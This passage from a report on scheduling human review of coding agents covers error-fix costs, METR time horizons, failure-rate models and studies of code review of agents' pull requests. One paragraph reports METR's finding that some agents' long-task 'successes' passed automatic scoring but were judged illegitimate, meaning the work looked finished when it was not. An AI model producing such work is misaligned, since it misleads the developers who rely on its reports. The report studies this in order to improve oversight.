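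The researchers' formula for fix times may also have hidden some errors that took a long time to fix. Suppose a two-hour test session turns up a misunderstood requirement that takes 100 minutes to sort out and three typing errors that take the other 20. The formula would assign 30 minutes to each of the four. But a slow test that finds few errors makes each one appear to take longer to fix than it did, as Menzies and colleagues acknowledge, so the net bias isn't clear.

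The data end before delivery, so they leave out the stage where the older literature reports its highest ratios. Menzies and colleagues answer that the older charts already showed costs rising 40-fold or more before delivery, so some of that rise should have appeared in their data. This is evidence against the old curves, but it doesn't show what an error costs once customers have the software.

The study's most important limitation for agents is probably the process its teams followed. Developers checked their own work against a personal list of common mistakes, and then colleagues inspected it. The teams removed 44% of their defects before they started coding. These reviews may have caught the errors that would have spread furthest, leaving mostly local ones for the testers to find. If so, late corrections took little effort partly because the teams had reviewed so much early. An agent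 that works for hours without a person examining its plan doesn't have that protection, and the study doesn't show that the agent can do without it.

Two of the study's four authors worked for the institute that created the process, which they disclose. They don't claim the result holds for teams that work differently, and they suggest the effect may survive in very large systems. They tried to look at narrower groups of projects, but the two largest had only 17 and 12 projects.

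A smaller analysis did find a gentle rise. Derek Jones, a software researcher (not the Capers Jones who measured requirements growth), examined 7,000 defects from one safety-critical software project. In *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021), he fitted a curve in which the time to fix an error grows with the square root of the number of phases between making it and finding it. If a fix takes ten minutes one phase later, it takes about 14 after two phases and 20 after four. Derek Jones chose how to group the phases and treated them as equally spaced, so the exact curve is uncertain, but he thinks a better model would probably still show an upward trend. A doubling over four phases is close to what happened to the median requirements error in the 171 projects.

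All of these comparisons also call for caution because the errors people find late may have been harder to fix from the start. A commenter on *Diseased disciplines* gives the example of two programs that add up a list of numbers. A mistake in a simple program shows up at once, but a mistake in one that divides the work among several processors may cause a failure only rarely, and it will be hard to fix whenever someone finds it. Average fix times would then rise with delay even if delay didn't make any error harder to fix.

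After reading around the subject, Hillel Wayne tentatively reaches a similar conclusion in the newsletter *Computer Things* (2021), that some errors do cost more to fix late and that these tend to be design problems. In one study he cites, the errors that took six days or more to fix included features that interfered with each other and poor performance across the whole system. Wayne says he hadn't checked all the papers carefully, so his conclusion is an informed opinion more than a finding.

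### When delay is expensive

The studies' findings differ less when grouped by type of project and type of error. To decide how long an agent can safely run, a team should ask what will have happened to an error by the time someone finds it.

The most common problem is that later work builds on the error, and the amount to fix depends on how the code is organised as well as how long the agent has run. If the like counter sits in one module that other features use, correcting the rule there may correct them all. But if the agent has copied the counting logic into the notifications, the popular posts and the weekly email, someone has to find every copy. That search would be harder if the code gets messier as agents keep changing it.

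Correcting an error after release creates problems that have little to do with programming. Customers may have relied on the wrong behaviour, and support staff have to explain the change. An error in a billing system could also require refunds. On a website, the team can at least replace the faulty version for everyone at once.

Errors in devices are harder to correct. Summarizing his limited data in *Another question*, Derek Jones (2018) wrote that an error is generally cheap to fix when the code is cheap to run, expensive when testing the fix requires costly equipment, and can be very expensive when many devices are in the field. He explained in a later comment that if those devices have no suitable connection, customers may have to send them back or technicians may have to visit.

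Lost data can make an error impossible to correct fully. Suppose a developer wants to allow one like per person, which requires a record of who clicked, but the agent builds a counter that stores only a running total for each post. Before release, the agent can change the database in a few minutes. After a month in use, it can still change the database, but nobody can work out how many of a post's 900 likes were repeat clicks. A command that deletes records can do this kind of damage in seconds.

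An error is easy to correct late if it is in a self-contained part of an unreleased program, the program runs on an ordinary computer, and the team has kept earlier versions it can return to. Much everyday agent work probably meets these conditions, at least until somebody merges it. Letting an agent work for hours on an isolated copy of the code is therefore much less risky than letting it work for the same time on a live system. Merging or releasing the code can make an error much harder to correct than another hour of isolated work would.

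### Do agents make late corrections cheaper?

Coding agents should weaken the delayed issue effect in one respect. McConnell's hundreds of lines and dozens of tests were expensive because people had to rewrite them. An agent can do much of that rewriting in minutes, without a person's reluctance to discard earlier work.

However, people still have to notice the error, decide what the software should do instead and check the result. These steps probably remain time-consuming. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues about doing a full re-review after each fix, which will take longer when the agent has built more.

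Developers also can't count on agents to fix their own errors. The low repair rates in the *BOBA* experiments are consistent with errors becoming harder to remove as work accumulates, but also with easy errors disappearing quickly and hard ones remaining. The older data has the same ambiguity. The experiments also didn't measure how much effort a repair takes once a person has pointed out the mistake.

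None of the studies described here directly measured how the time needed to correct an error grows with delay. Measuring this is fairly easy with agents but would have been almost impossible with human teams, because a team asked to build the same product twice would remember its first attempt. A researcher could plant one misunderstanding in a task, let copies of the same agent work for ten minutes, one hour or three hours, and then give each copy the same correction. The researcher should record the agent's working time and the reviewer's time separately, because they may grow at very different rates.

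Suppose the agent misreads the request for the like button at minute three and the developer notices at minute ten. The developer spends two minutes explaining the mistake, the agent spends seven minutes redoing the work, and the developer spends five minutes checking the new version. The correction takes seven minutes of each party's time.

Now suppose the developer notices the error after three hours. The explanation still takes two minutes, but the developer also spends 15 minutes working out which later features depend on the counter and 45 minutes reviewing the new version. The agent may have to redo up to 177 minutes of work.

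| Time spent on the correction | Noticed at minute 10 | Noticed after 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 7 minutes | up to 177 minutes |
| Developer | 7 minutes | 62 minutes |

The delay has multiplied the agent's time by about 25 and the developer's by about nine. The developer's hour probably still matters more, because the developer can't do anything else with it, while the agent can work overnight or alongside other agents. If agents became ten times faster, the same correction would take the agent less than 18 minutes but would still take the developer an hour. The developer might even need longer, because a faster agent would have built much more on the mistake in those three hours.

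The developer can sometimes save time by discarding the run and starting again from a corrected request. This uses more of the agent's time than a repair would, but nobody has to trace what depended on the old counter. Restarting makes most sense before the developer has reviewed much of the old version. After a long review, a small repair may be better if the developer can compare the two versions and confirm that the agent changed nothing else. Once users have put data into the system, starting again may no longer be possible.

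Reviewing earlier doesn't always save effort, either. Derek Jones points out that the usual argument for early detection leaves out the cost of detecting the error. People who won't read a requirements document may be willing to try the software, and some coding mistakes only appear when the parts are combined. A developer could read "add a like counter" in the agent's plan several times without seeing anything wrong, then find the mistake in seconds by clicking the finished button twice. A good time to check for an error like that is as soon as the button works, before the agent builds on it.

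## How coding agents go wrong on long runs, compared with human teams

A review schedule depends on how often agents make errors and how hard those errors are to correct. Much of the evidence comes from METR, which gives people and agents the same tasks and compares the results. Its main measure, the time horizon, is the estimated task length at which an agent is as likely to fail as to succeed.

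### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR explains how it calculates this horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

For most tasks, the researchers first time skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, who are paid to finish as quickly as they can. They then take the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For tasks without reliable times, they use experts' estimates.

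Next they run the agent six times on each task, score the results, and fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the time a human takes. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for ten hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. An agent five times as fast as a person would finish a ten-hour task in two hours. METR doesn't publish exact running times because they vary too much with the set-up.

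METR writes clear instructions for its tasks and nobody revises the goal halfway through, so the horizon is also a poor measure of how often agents misread goals, and it doesn't measure how they handle goals that change. The people METR times know as little about the project as a new hire would, so a developer who already knows the code would probably be quicker.

### The figures for late 2026

Horizons have grown so fast that METR has had trouble measuring them. In the 2025 paper, leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. By February 2026, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking that number literally. Cotra gave a wide 95% confidence interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly everything in the test suite.

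In November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times in the new task suite are estimates.

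METR's time horizons could change considerably if its figures for how long tasks take people are wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated the effect of all these figures being off by about as much as one person's time differs from another's in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of ten hours could be a little over four hours or 23 hours. The horizons' doubling time would hardly change.

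Time horizons also shrink a lot when the agent has to be more reliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises a May 2026 METR report that put the best public models' time horizon at about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only 1.5 hours at 80%.

The figures are lower still on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) published data on how the company's own researchers use agents. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) used those data and similar figures from Google to compare real work with METR's chart. Faisal reports that the 80% horizon was about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for comparable models were 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

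Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which relies on a general index of AI capability instead of direct measurements. But another study also suggests that real work is harder. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Agents' results also vary widely by type of work. Using OpenAI's data, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A team that uses the same run length for every job will therefore review some too often and others too late.

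### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to turn a horizon into an error rate. Ord assumes that a task consists of many small steps, that failing any one of them ruins the task, and that the chance of failing is the same in every minute of human working time. The agent's chance of success then halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, called the half-life, which is the agent's 50% horizon.

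To derive the formula, call the error rate r and split a task of length t into n equal pieces. The chance of failing in each piece is about rt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is:

(1 − rt/n)^n

As the pieces get smaller, this approaches e^(−rt). At the 50% horizon, h, the chance of success is one half, so e^(−rh) = 1/2. Solving for r gives:

r = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.69 / h

Substituting this into e^(−rt) gives:

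success = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success. For example, an agent with a 70% chance of completing one task has a 49% chance of completing a task twice as long.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of ten hours and a team wants it to succeed 90% of the time. Then 2^(−t/10) = 0.9, so t = 10 × log₂(1/0.9), or 1.52 hours. The table gives t for other success rates and converts it to running time for an agent that works five times as fast as a person.

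| Success rate wanted | Longest task, in human time | Agent's running time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | under 2 minutes |

The error rate in this example is 0.069 per hour of human time. For an agent working at five times human speed, it is 0.35 per hour of agent work, or about a 29% chance that an error in any given hour makes the task fail. A team can use this rate to calculate a review interval, but it includes only errors that make a task fail. If an agent makes a mistake and repairs it, METR still records a success, so the rate understates how often agents make mistakes.

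### Does the rate stay constant?

If the error rate is constant, an agent's tenth hour of work is no more likely to contain an error than its first. If the rate rises during a task, reviews should get closer together as the run goes on. If it falls, the early reviews are the most useful.

Ord supported the constant rate by drawing exponential curves over METR's data for six agents. The curves fitted about as well as METR's own, although they have one adjustable number instead of two. He didn't run a formal statistical comparison and said someone should.

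The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites later METR figures of about 20 and 55 minutes for the same model, a ratio of 0.36. Both ratios are fairly close to the prediction.

The May 2026 figures are much further from the constant-rate model. The 80% horizon is 1.5 hours, only an eighth of the 50% horizon of 12 hours. The next table compares the model with a curve of the type METR fits, drawn through both figures.

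| Task length, in human time | Success at a constant rate | Success on the curve through both horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 93% |
| 1.5 hours | 92% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 39% |

The constant-rate model overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. A team that wanted 90% success could assign tasks of up to 1 hour 49 minutes according to the model, but only 27 minutes according to the curve. Anyone who needs high reliability should start from the 80% horizon, because the 50% horizon can make an agent look several times safer than it is.

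The shape of the curve suggests that the error rate falls as a task goes on. Other researchers have fitted Weibull curves, whose shape parameter is 1 if the error rate is constant and below 1 if it falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Hamilton that found shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord changed his mind in 2026, concluding that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their error rates decline during a task.

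Zhao shows that success curves can't support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose an agent has an error rate of 0.02 per hour on half of its tasks and 0.4 on the other half. Its average success rate will be 45% on eight-hour tasks and 36% on sixteen-hour tasks. More than half of the runs fail in the first eight hours, but less than a fifth of the rest fail in the next eight. The agent seems to become more reliable even though neither error rate has changed, because it has failed nearly all the hard tasks by hour eight and the remaining successes are almost all on easy ones.

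Tasks of similar length do seem to differ in how reliably an agent completes them. METR examined tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is about the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5. The agent succeeded every time on roughly a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. OpenAI's figures for checking training runs and for inference code also suggest that the kind of task can matter as much as its length.

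Repeated runs can separate the two explanations. If each task has its own constant error rate, succeeding at it four times in a row is as hard as succeeding once at a task four times as long. The 50% horizon for four straight successes should then be a quarter of the ordinary one, however much the tasks vary in difficulty. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's runs, in which this horizon was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3. In Zhao's model, this corresponds to a shape of about 1.6, which means the error rate rises during a task. Zhao also describes a separate, anonymous study that found shapes above 1 after correcting for differences in difficulty.

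These calculations assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task, which nobody can check from final results alone. Zhao tested a version of this assumption in four experiments with two open reasoning models, using an artificial task whose steps a program could check. The models worked on the same problem at two lengths, and Zhao compared their accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on those steps when they had to do twice as many in total. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop.

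An agent may do worse on long tasks because its performance declines as it works, or because a bigger assignment makes every step harder from the start. A review halfway through would help with the first problem. For the second, it would be better to divide the assignment into smaller ones, since pausing for review doesn't make the assignment any smaller. Zhao's task was artificial and the models weren't writing software, so a team would have to test this on its own work.

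The constant rate also fails for very short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Few people will review an agent every two minutes, so this matters less for scheduling than the uncertainty about long tasks.

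For now, a team can reasonably start its calculation with a constant failure rate, as long as it also tries higher and lower rates. The evidence doesn't justify spacing reviews further apart as a run continues on the assumption that an agent becomes more reliable the longer it lasts.

### Recovering from an error

People's success declines more slowly with task length than agents' success does. In METR's original data, people had about a 50% success rate at 1.5 hours. A constant rate would leave about 0.4% at 12 hours, but more than 20% of people still succeeded. (Ord puts the prediction at 6.25%, which is actually the figure for six hours.)

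Ord suggests that people may be better than agents at correcting failed steps. He also points out that the data combine people of different ability, which would flatten the curve even if nobody corrected anything, just as mixing easy and hard tasks would. The human advantage is therefore plausible but unproven.

Agents can recover from some errors. Kwa and colleagues list adapting to mistakes among the main reasons that horizons have grown. But their tasks are separate, so errors in one task don't carry over to the next. In the *BOBA* experiments, where errors stayed in the code, agents seldom repaired them.

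One possible reason is that models imitate their own mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a plan and all the knowledge they needed for a long task, so that any failure had to come from carrying out the steps. The models were more likely to make a mistake when the conversation already contained their own earlier mistakes, which the paper calls self-conditioning. This effect was separate from the general difficulty of handling a long conversation, and larger models were no better at avoiding it.

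This could make a long run deteriorate quickly. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. If early errors lower its accuracy to 98%, it has an even chance of completing only 34 more steps without another error. A small improvement from 99% to 99.9% would raise the original 69 steps to 693.

Self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for current coding agents, because they use models that reason before they answer. Sinha and colleagues found that this reasoning reduced the effect. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, the open model Qwen3 stayed relatively stable up to the hundredth turn when it could think first. However, asking a model to reconsider its work can lead it to replace correct answers with wrong ones. A developer who tells an agent to "check everything again" should review all of its changes, not just the fixes.

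Starting a new session may help an agent that has made several errors, since the new conversation won't contain them. But the developer also has to remove the faulty code. If the agent has built a like counter that counts every click, an agent in a new session will find that counter in the project and may treat it as correct.

### When agents keep changing the same code

Long tasks remain difficult for coding agents even when they have plenty of computing time. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 20 tasks in software engineering and related fields that require hours of work. Attempts averaged 27.2 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and the longest used 877 million. In June 2026, the leading coding agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks, though newer models may do better.

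An agent's final score doesn't show when the attempt went wrong. Suppose two agents both fail after six hours, one because it chose the wrong design in the first ten minutes and the other because it broke a working program near the end. An early review could have caught the first mistake and prevented nearly six hours of wasted work, but it would have happened too soon to catch the second.

Benchmarks that divide the work into stages can show more. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives agents a series of dependent requests on one codebase, with reference solutions that reach tens of thousands of lines. The agent has several hours for each request and must build on the code it wrote for the previous ones. This is close to how a team would use an agent on a real product, because nobody replaces the agent's earlier work with a clean version before asking for the next feature.

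In *FeatureArc*, which also has stages, agents did worse after a failed stage, either because of their own earlier code or because the whole project was difficult. A researcher could find out which by replacing the agent's code with a correct version before some stages. If the agent then did much better, its earlier code was the problem, and a human review between stages would probably be worthwhile.

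Tests can also miss a gradual decline in quality, because code that repeats the same logic in several places can pass as easily as well-organised code. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when its researchers judge the whole result than under automatic scoring. That finding concerns single tasks, so it doesn't show how quickly quality falls over repeated changes.

Code gets messier over time whether people or agents write it. To learn whether this happens faster with agents, researchers would have to give human developers the same series of requests. A reviewer who checks only whether each new feature works may not notice that the code is becoming harder to change. Reading the code's structure every few features would reveal this sooner, but would take more of the reviewer's time.

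### How agents differ from a human team

METR used timings to compare people and agents directly, but the people were individual contractors working on unfamiliar tasks. Comparisons with whole teams usually combine a measurement of agents with an assumption about how people behave.

If an agent works five times as fast as a person, it does a developer's eight-hour day of work in 1 hour 36 minutes. A team that meets every morning hears about one day of each developer's work at a time, but the agent could do five days' worth between meetings. A review schedule designed for people would therefore leave far more agent work unexamined between reviews, even if the agent made no more mistakes per task than a person.

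Human developers also get informal, unscheduled reviews. Someone building the like button might ask a colleague over lunch whether visitors without accounts can use it. Baumann and colleagues found that agents seldom stop to ask. None of the human studies described here counted how often developers ask each other questions, so they don't show how large the difference is.

Asking fewer questions probably means guessing more, and guesses led to many of the misreadings that Tang and colleagues counted. People guess too, but a developer who has worked on the product for years will often guess correctly and may mention the decision later. An agent can write down its assumptions if told to. A reviewer could then see within a minute that the agent assumed visitors can't like posts, instead of discovering it in the code.

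Agents and human teams also differ in what they remember between sessions, though people mostly argue this from experience. METR compares the knowledge behind its tasks to that of a new hire or a freelance contractor. A new hire learns the project over the following months, while an agent starts each session with only the files, instructions and saved notes that its harness provides. If a reviewer explains on Monday that likes must be limited to one per person, the agent may not apply that limit on Tuesday unless somebody has recorded it. Teams should save corrections in the project's standing instructions, or they may have to repeat them.

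Agents also produce work that looks finished when it isn't. Metavert reports METR's finding that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate. Those runs had passed the scoring, so an automatic check would have accepted them. The figure comes from a benchmark, so it doesn't show how often agents mislead developers in ordinary work. Human developers also sometimes call unfinished work complete, but there is no equivalent figure for them. A team can protect itself by hiding some tests from the agent and having a person try the result after a long run.

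Using a second copy of the agent as a reviewer may be less effective than it sounds, because copies of the same agent tend to fail at the same tasks. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt, six attempts at a task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. For GPT-5, that happened on roughly two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data, where all the runs in a set of repeated runs ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

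Those figures are for doing a task, and checking someone else's work may be easier. A copy that would have written the faulty double-click query might still spot the fault when told to look for one. It is less likely to notice a misreading of the request, because it will probably read the same ambiguous sentence the same way. A human colleague might share the misunderstanding, but can remember what the product team said last week or ask them.

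## What human code review catches and what it costs

A human reviewer may catch a misunderstanding that a second copy of the agent would share. But reviewers miss many errors, and they seem to miss more when they have more code to read.

### What reviewers found in human code

Formal code review began with the inspections that Michael Fagan described at IBM in 1976. *The End of Code Review* lists their six stages: planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. The inspections could take up to 3% of a project's total effort.

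In their 2001 list of findings on software defects, Boehm and Basili estimated that peer reviews catch about 60% of defects. The results behind that estimate ranged from 31% to 93%. Differences in how carefully people reviewed and how hard the defects were to see probably explain some of that range.

The estimate predates pull requests. Today a few colleagues usually read a change and comment on it when they have time, and this lighter review may find fewer serious faults. According to *The End of Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird found in 2013 that reviewers at Microsoft mostly commented on style, small improvements and intent, although finding defects was a main reason for reviewing. Czerwonka and colleagues, also writing about Microsoft, concluded in 2015 that code reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research,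 reports that only about 1% of review comments address security.

Counting review comments about bugs doesn't show what share of bugs reviewers catch, because reviewers may write few such comments when the code has few bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links greater participation in review to fewer defects after release. This correlation doesn't show that review prevents defects, because teams that review thoroughly may be careful in other ways too.

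### Why large changes are harder to review

Google advises its engineers that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines is usually too large. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes this guidance and cites two studies that support it. A 2017 study found that larger changes did worse on every measure of review effectiveness the researchers considered, and a 2019 study found that reviewers were more effective on smaller changes.

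Reviewers also pay less attention to the end of a change than to its beginning. Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli (2022), in *First Come First Served*, analysed comments on 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Files near the top of a pull request received more comments than files further down, even after the researchers controlled for factors such as the number of lines added. In a later experiment, they switched the positions of the files containing defects. Reviewers had 64% lower odds of finding one of the two types of defect when its file came last, but position made no difference for the other type.

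The 64% drop is in the odds of finding a defect, which are the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it, and not in percentage points. If reviewers find 60% of such defects in the first file, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5. Cutting those odds by 64% gives 0.54, which is a 35% chance of finding the defect. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), a later study of file order, reports that reviewers also spent significantly less time on later files.

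Complex code has a similar effect. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a code revision. Developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no statistically supported effect.

The evidence that splitting a large change into smaller parts improves review is weaker than one might expect. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) tested this on 28 professional developers and graduate students. Participants who reviewed a change in coherent parts reported fewer false problems but found no more real defects. An experiment this small could easily miss a moderate improvement. Participants also reviewed finished work, whereas a developer who reviews an agent's work halfway through a run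 can correct the agent before it writes the rest.

### What the data on agents' pull requests show

Agents have given reviewers more to read. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) cites a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted the agent Cursor. The projects added nearly four times as much code in the first month as they had before, but the effect wore off after two months. The paper also cites records from more than 10,000 developers, in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

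It is less clear whether each pull request has grown. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that some studies find agents' pull requests larger than people's, while others find them smaller. The results depend partly on which agents and projects the researchers include.

Studies also differ on how often projects accept agents' work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises research in which projects merged fewer pull requests made with Claude Code than ones the same developers wrote themselves. But Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), which tracks public repositories, gives merge rates from 43.3% for the agent Jules to 91.5% for Claude Code.

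*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined pull requests meant to make software faster. In five repositories, 41% of the agents' pull requests were merged, against 80% of the human ones. More than half of this gap comes from pull requests merged without approval from someone other than the author, so it doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are stricter with agents. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the human ones, and nearly all of these were merged. Of the rest, people merged 61% of the human pull requests, usually their own, but only 12% of the agents'. These unapproved merges account for about 29 of the 80 percentage points for humans and 8 of the 41 for agents.

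Estimates of how much agent code gets no human review vary even more. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests on GitHub. They found no recorded review for 61.4% of them, and only AI tools had reviewed another 22.7%. Agarwal and colleagues looked only at merged pull requests and followed them over time. Amplifying examined 230 pull requests merged in May and June 2026.

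| Pull requests | Share with no human reviewer |
|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues: all agent pull requests | 84% |
| Duma and colleagues: agent pull requests in repositories that also had human ones | 70% |
| Duma and colleagues: human pull requests in those repositories | 69% |
| Agarwal and colleagues: merged agent pull requests, mid-2025 | over 50% |
| Agarwal and colleagues: merged agent pull requests, early 2026 | close to 14% |
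| Amplifying: merged agent pull requests, May–June 2026 | 44% |

In the same repositories, people reviewed agents' pull requests about as often as other people's. Much of the missing review therefore seems to come from projects that review few pull requests by anyone. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests in these repositories were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on human pull requests.

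Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues found that this developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests, while 21.5% of human pull requests were examined by only one person. Amplifying's figures differ greatly between agents, from 33.3% of pull requests with a human reviewer for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor, but they are based on only about 40 pull requests per agent. All these data come from public repositories, and companies may review their private code differently.

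### Do reviewers become less careful?

A recorded review may still be superficial. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025, 11,429 reviews in total. Between the earliest and latest tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of pull requests written by humans in the same repositories fell over those months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

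Reviewers may have approved more of the agents' work because the agents improved, which would be reasonable. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, but they think habituation is the better explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. That isn't strong evidence, since better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

Agarwal and colleagues treat this result as conflicting with their own finding that the share of unreviewed merges fell. Both results could be right if more agent pull requests are getting a human reviewer but each reviewer is looking less closely.

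Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Of the 239 practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 61.1% reported needing more evidence to approve a pull request written by AI than one written by a person. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI's change, compared with 19.4% for a person's. These answers describe intentions, so developers may still review less carefully when they are busy.

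### What reviewers do with an agent's code

Park and colleagues divide supervision into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching (correcting the agent with a new prompt), fixing code by hand, and updating saved instructions. Developers usually repeat several of these stages. A developer who finds a problem during review corrects the agent or the code and reviews again.

Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit discussions and found that developers struggled to keep the agent's work in line with their intent, maintain code quality and understand what the agent had built. In review, they looked for duplicated code and for work that wasn't in the plan, even if it seemed reasonable. Corrections could cause new problems. One developer described long sessions in which the agent's successive fixes built on its own earlier assumptions.

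The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 took shortcuts in reviews. They assumed the code followed the plan, took passing tests as proof that it worked, and skimmed the agent's output and summaries. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer had shipped a feature in the programming language Go, which they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line but could only say that the lines "looked legit".

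Even a reviewer who used all of these shortcuts could miss the error in the like counter, because none of them involves checking whether one person should be able to like a post twice. The plan is to "add a like counter", the agent's own tests pass when two clicks produce two likes, and the agent writes in its summary that the counter works. A developer who doesn't know the database may trust the agent on that part as well.

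How closely developers reviewed the agent's code depended partly on what would happen if it was wrong. One read and approved every line because colleagues might ask in a meeting exactly how the code behaved. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

### The cost of interrupting a developer

*The End of Code Review* estimates that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on code review, or four to six hours in a 40-hour week, citing a 2018 study of Google. Developers also routinely wait more than 24 hours for useful feedback on their code. An agent that finishes a task in twenty minutes could therefore spend far longer waiting for review than working, unless it has something else to do.

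The wait for review may grow as reviewers receive more agent code. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time between opening a pull request and reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. The researchers think longer queues explain the increase more than slower reading does.

Reviewers need time to understand code they didn't write. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who wanted to change a font size and first spent "quite a bit of time" working out the agent's code. Another developer compared reading the agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting.

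The developer also has to put aside other work and find their place in it again afterwards. None of the studies described here timed this or measured how long people take to get back into an agent's change after a break. But these delays recur at every checkpoint, so even a rough estimate of their length would affect the schedule.

Suppose an agent's code takes an hour to read, and each review adds ten minutes for understanding the context and returning to other work. Reading all the code in one review takes 70 minutes. Splitting it into four reviews takes 100 minutes in total, and splitting it into twelve takes 180. If each review adds only two minutes, twelve reviews take 84 minutes. A team can replace these invented figures with its own measurements, for example by recording how long reviewers spend before their first comment and how long they take afterwards to resume editing their own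 code.

How much a review disrupts a developer also depends on what they do while the agent works. Park and colleagues found that some developers supervised other agents while they waited, and one sometimes watched YouTube. A review interrupts little if the developer was only waiting for it, but someone supervising five agents has to recall what an agent is doing each time they switch to it.

### Why one late review isn't worth several early ones

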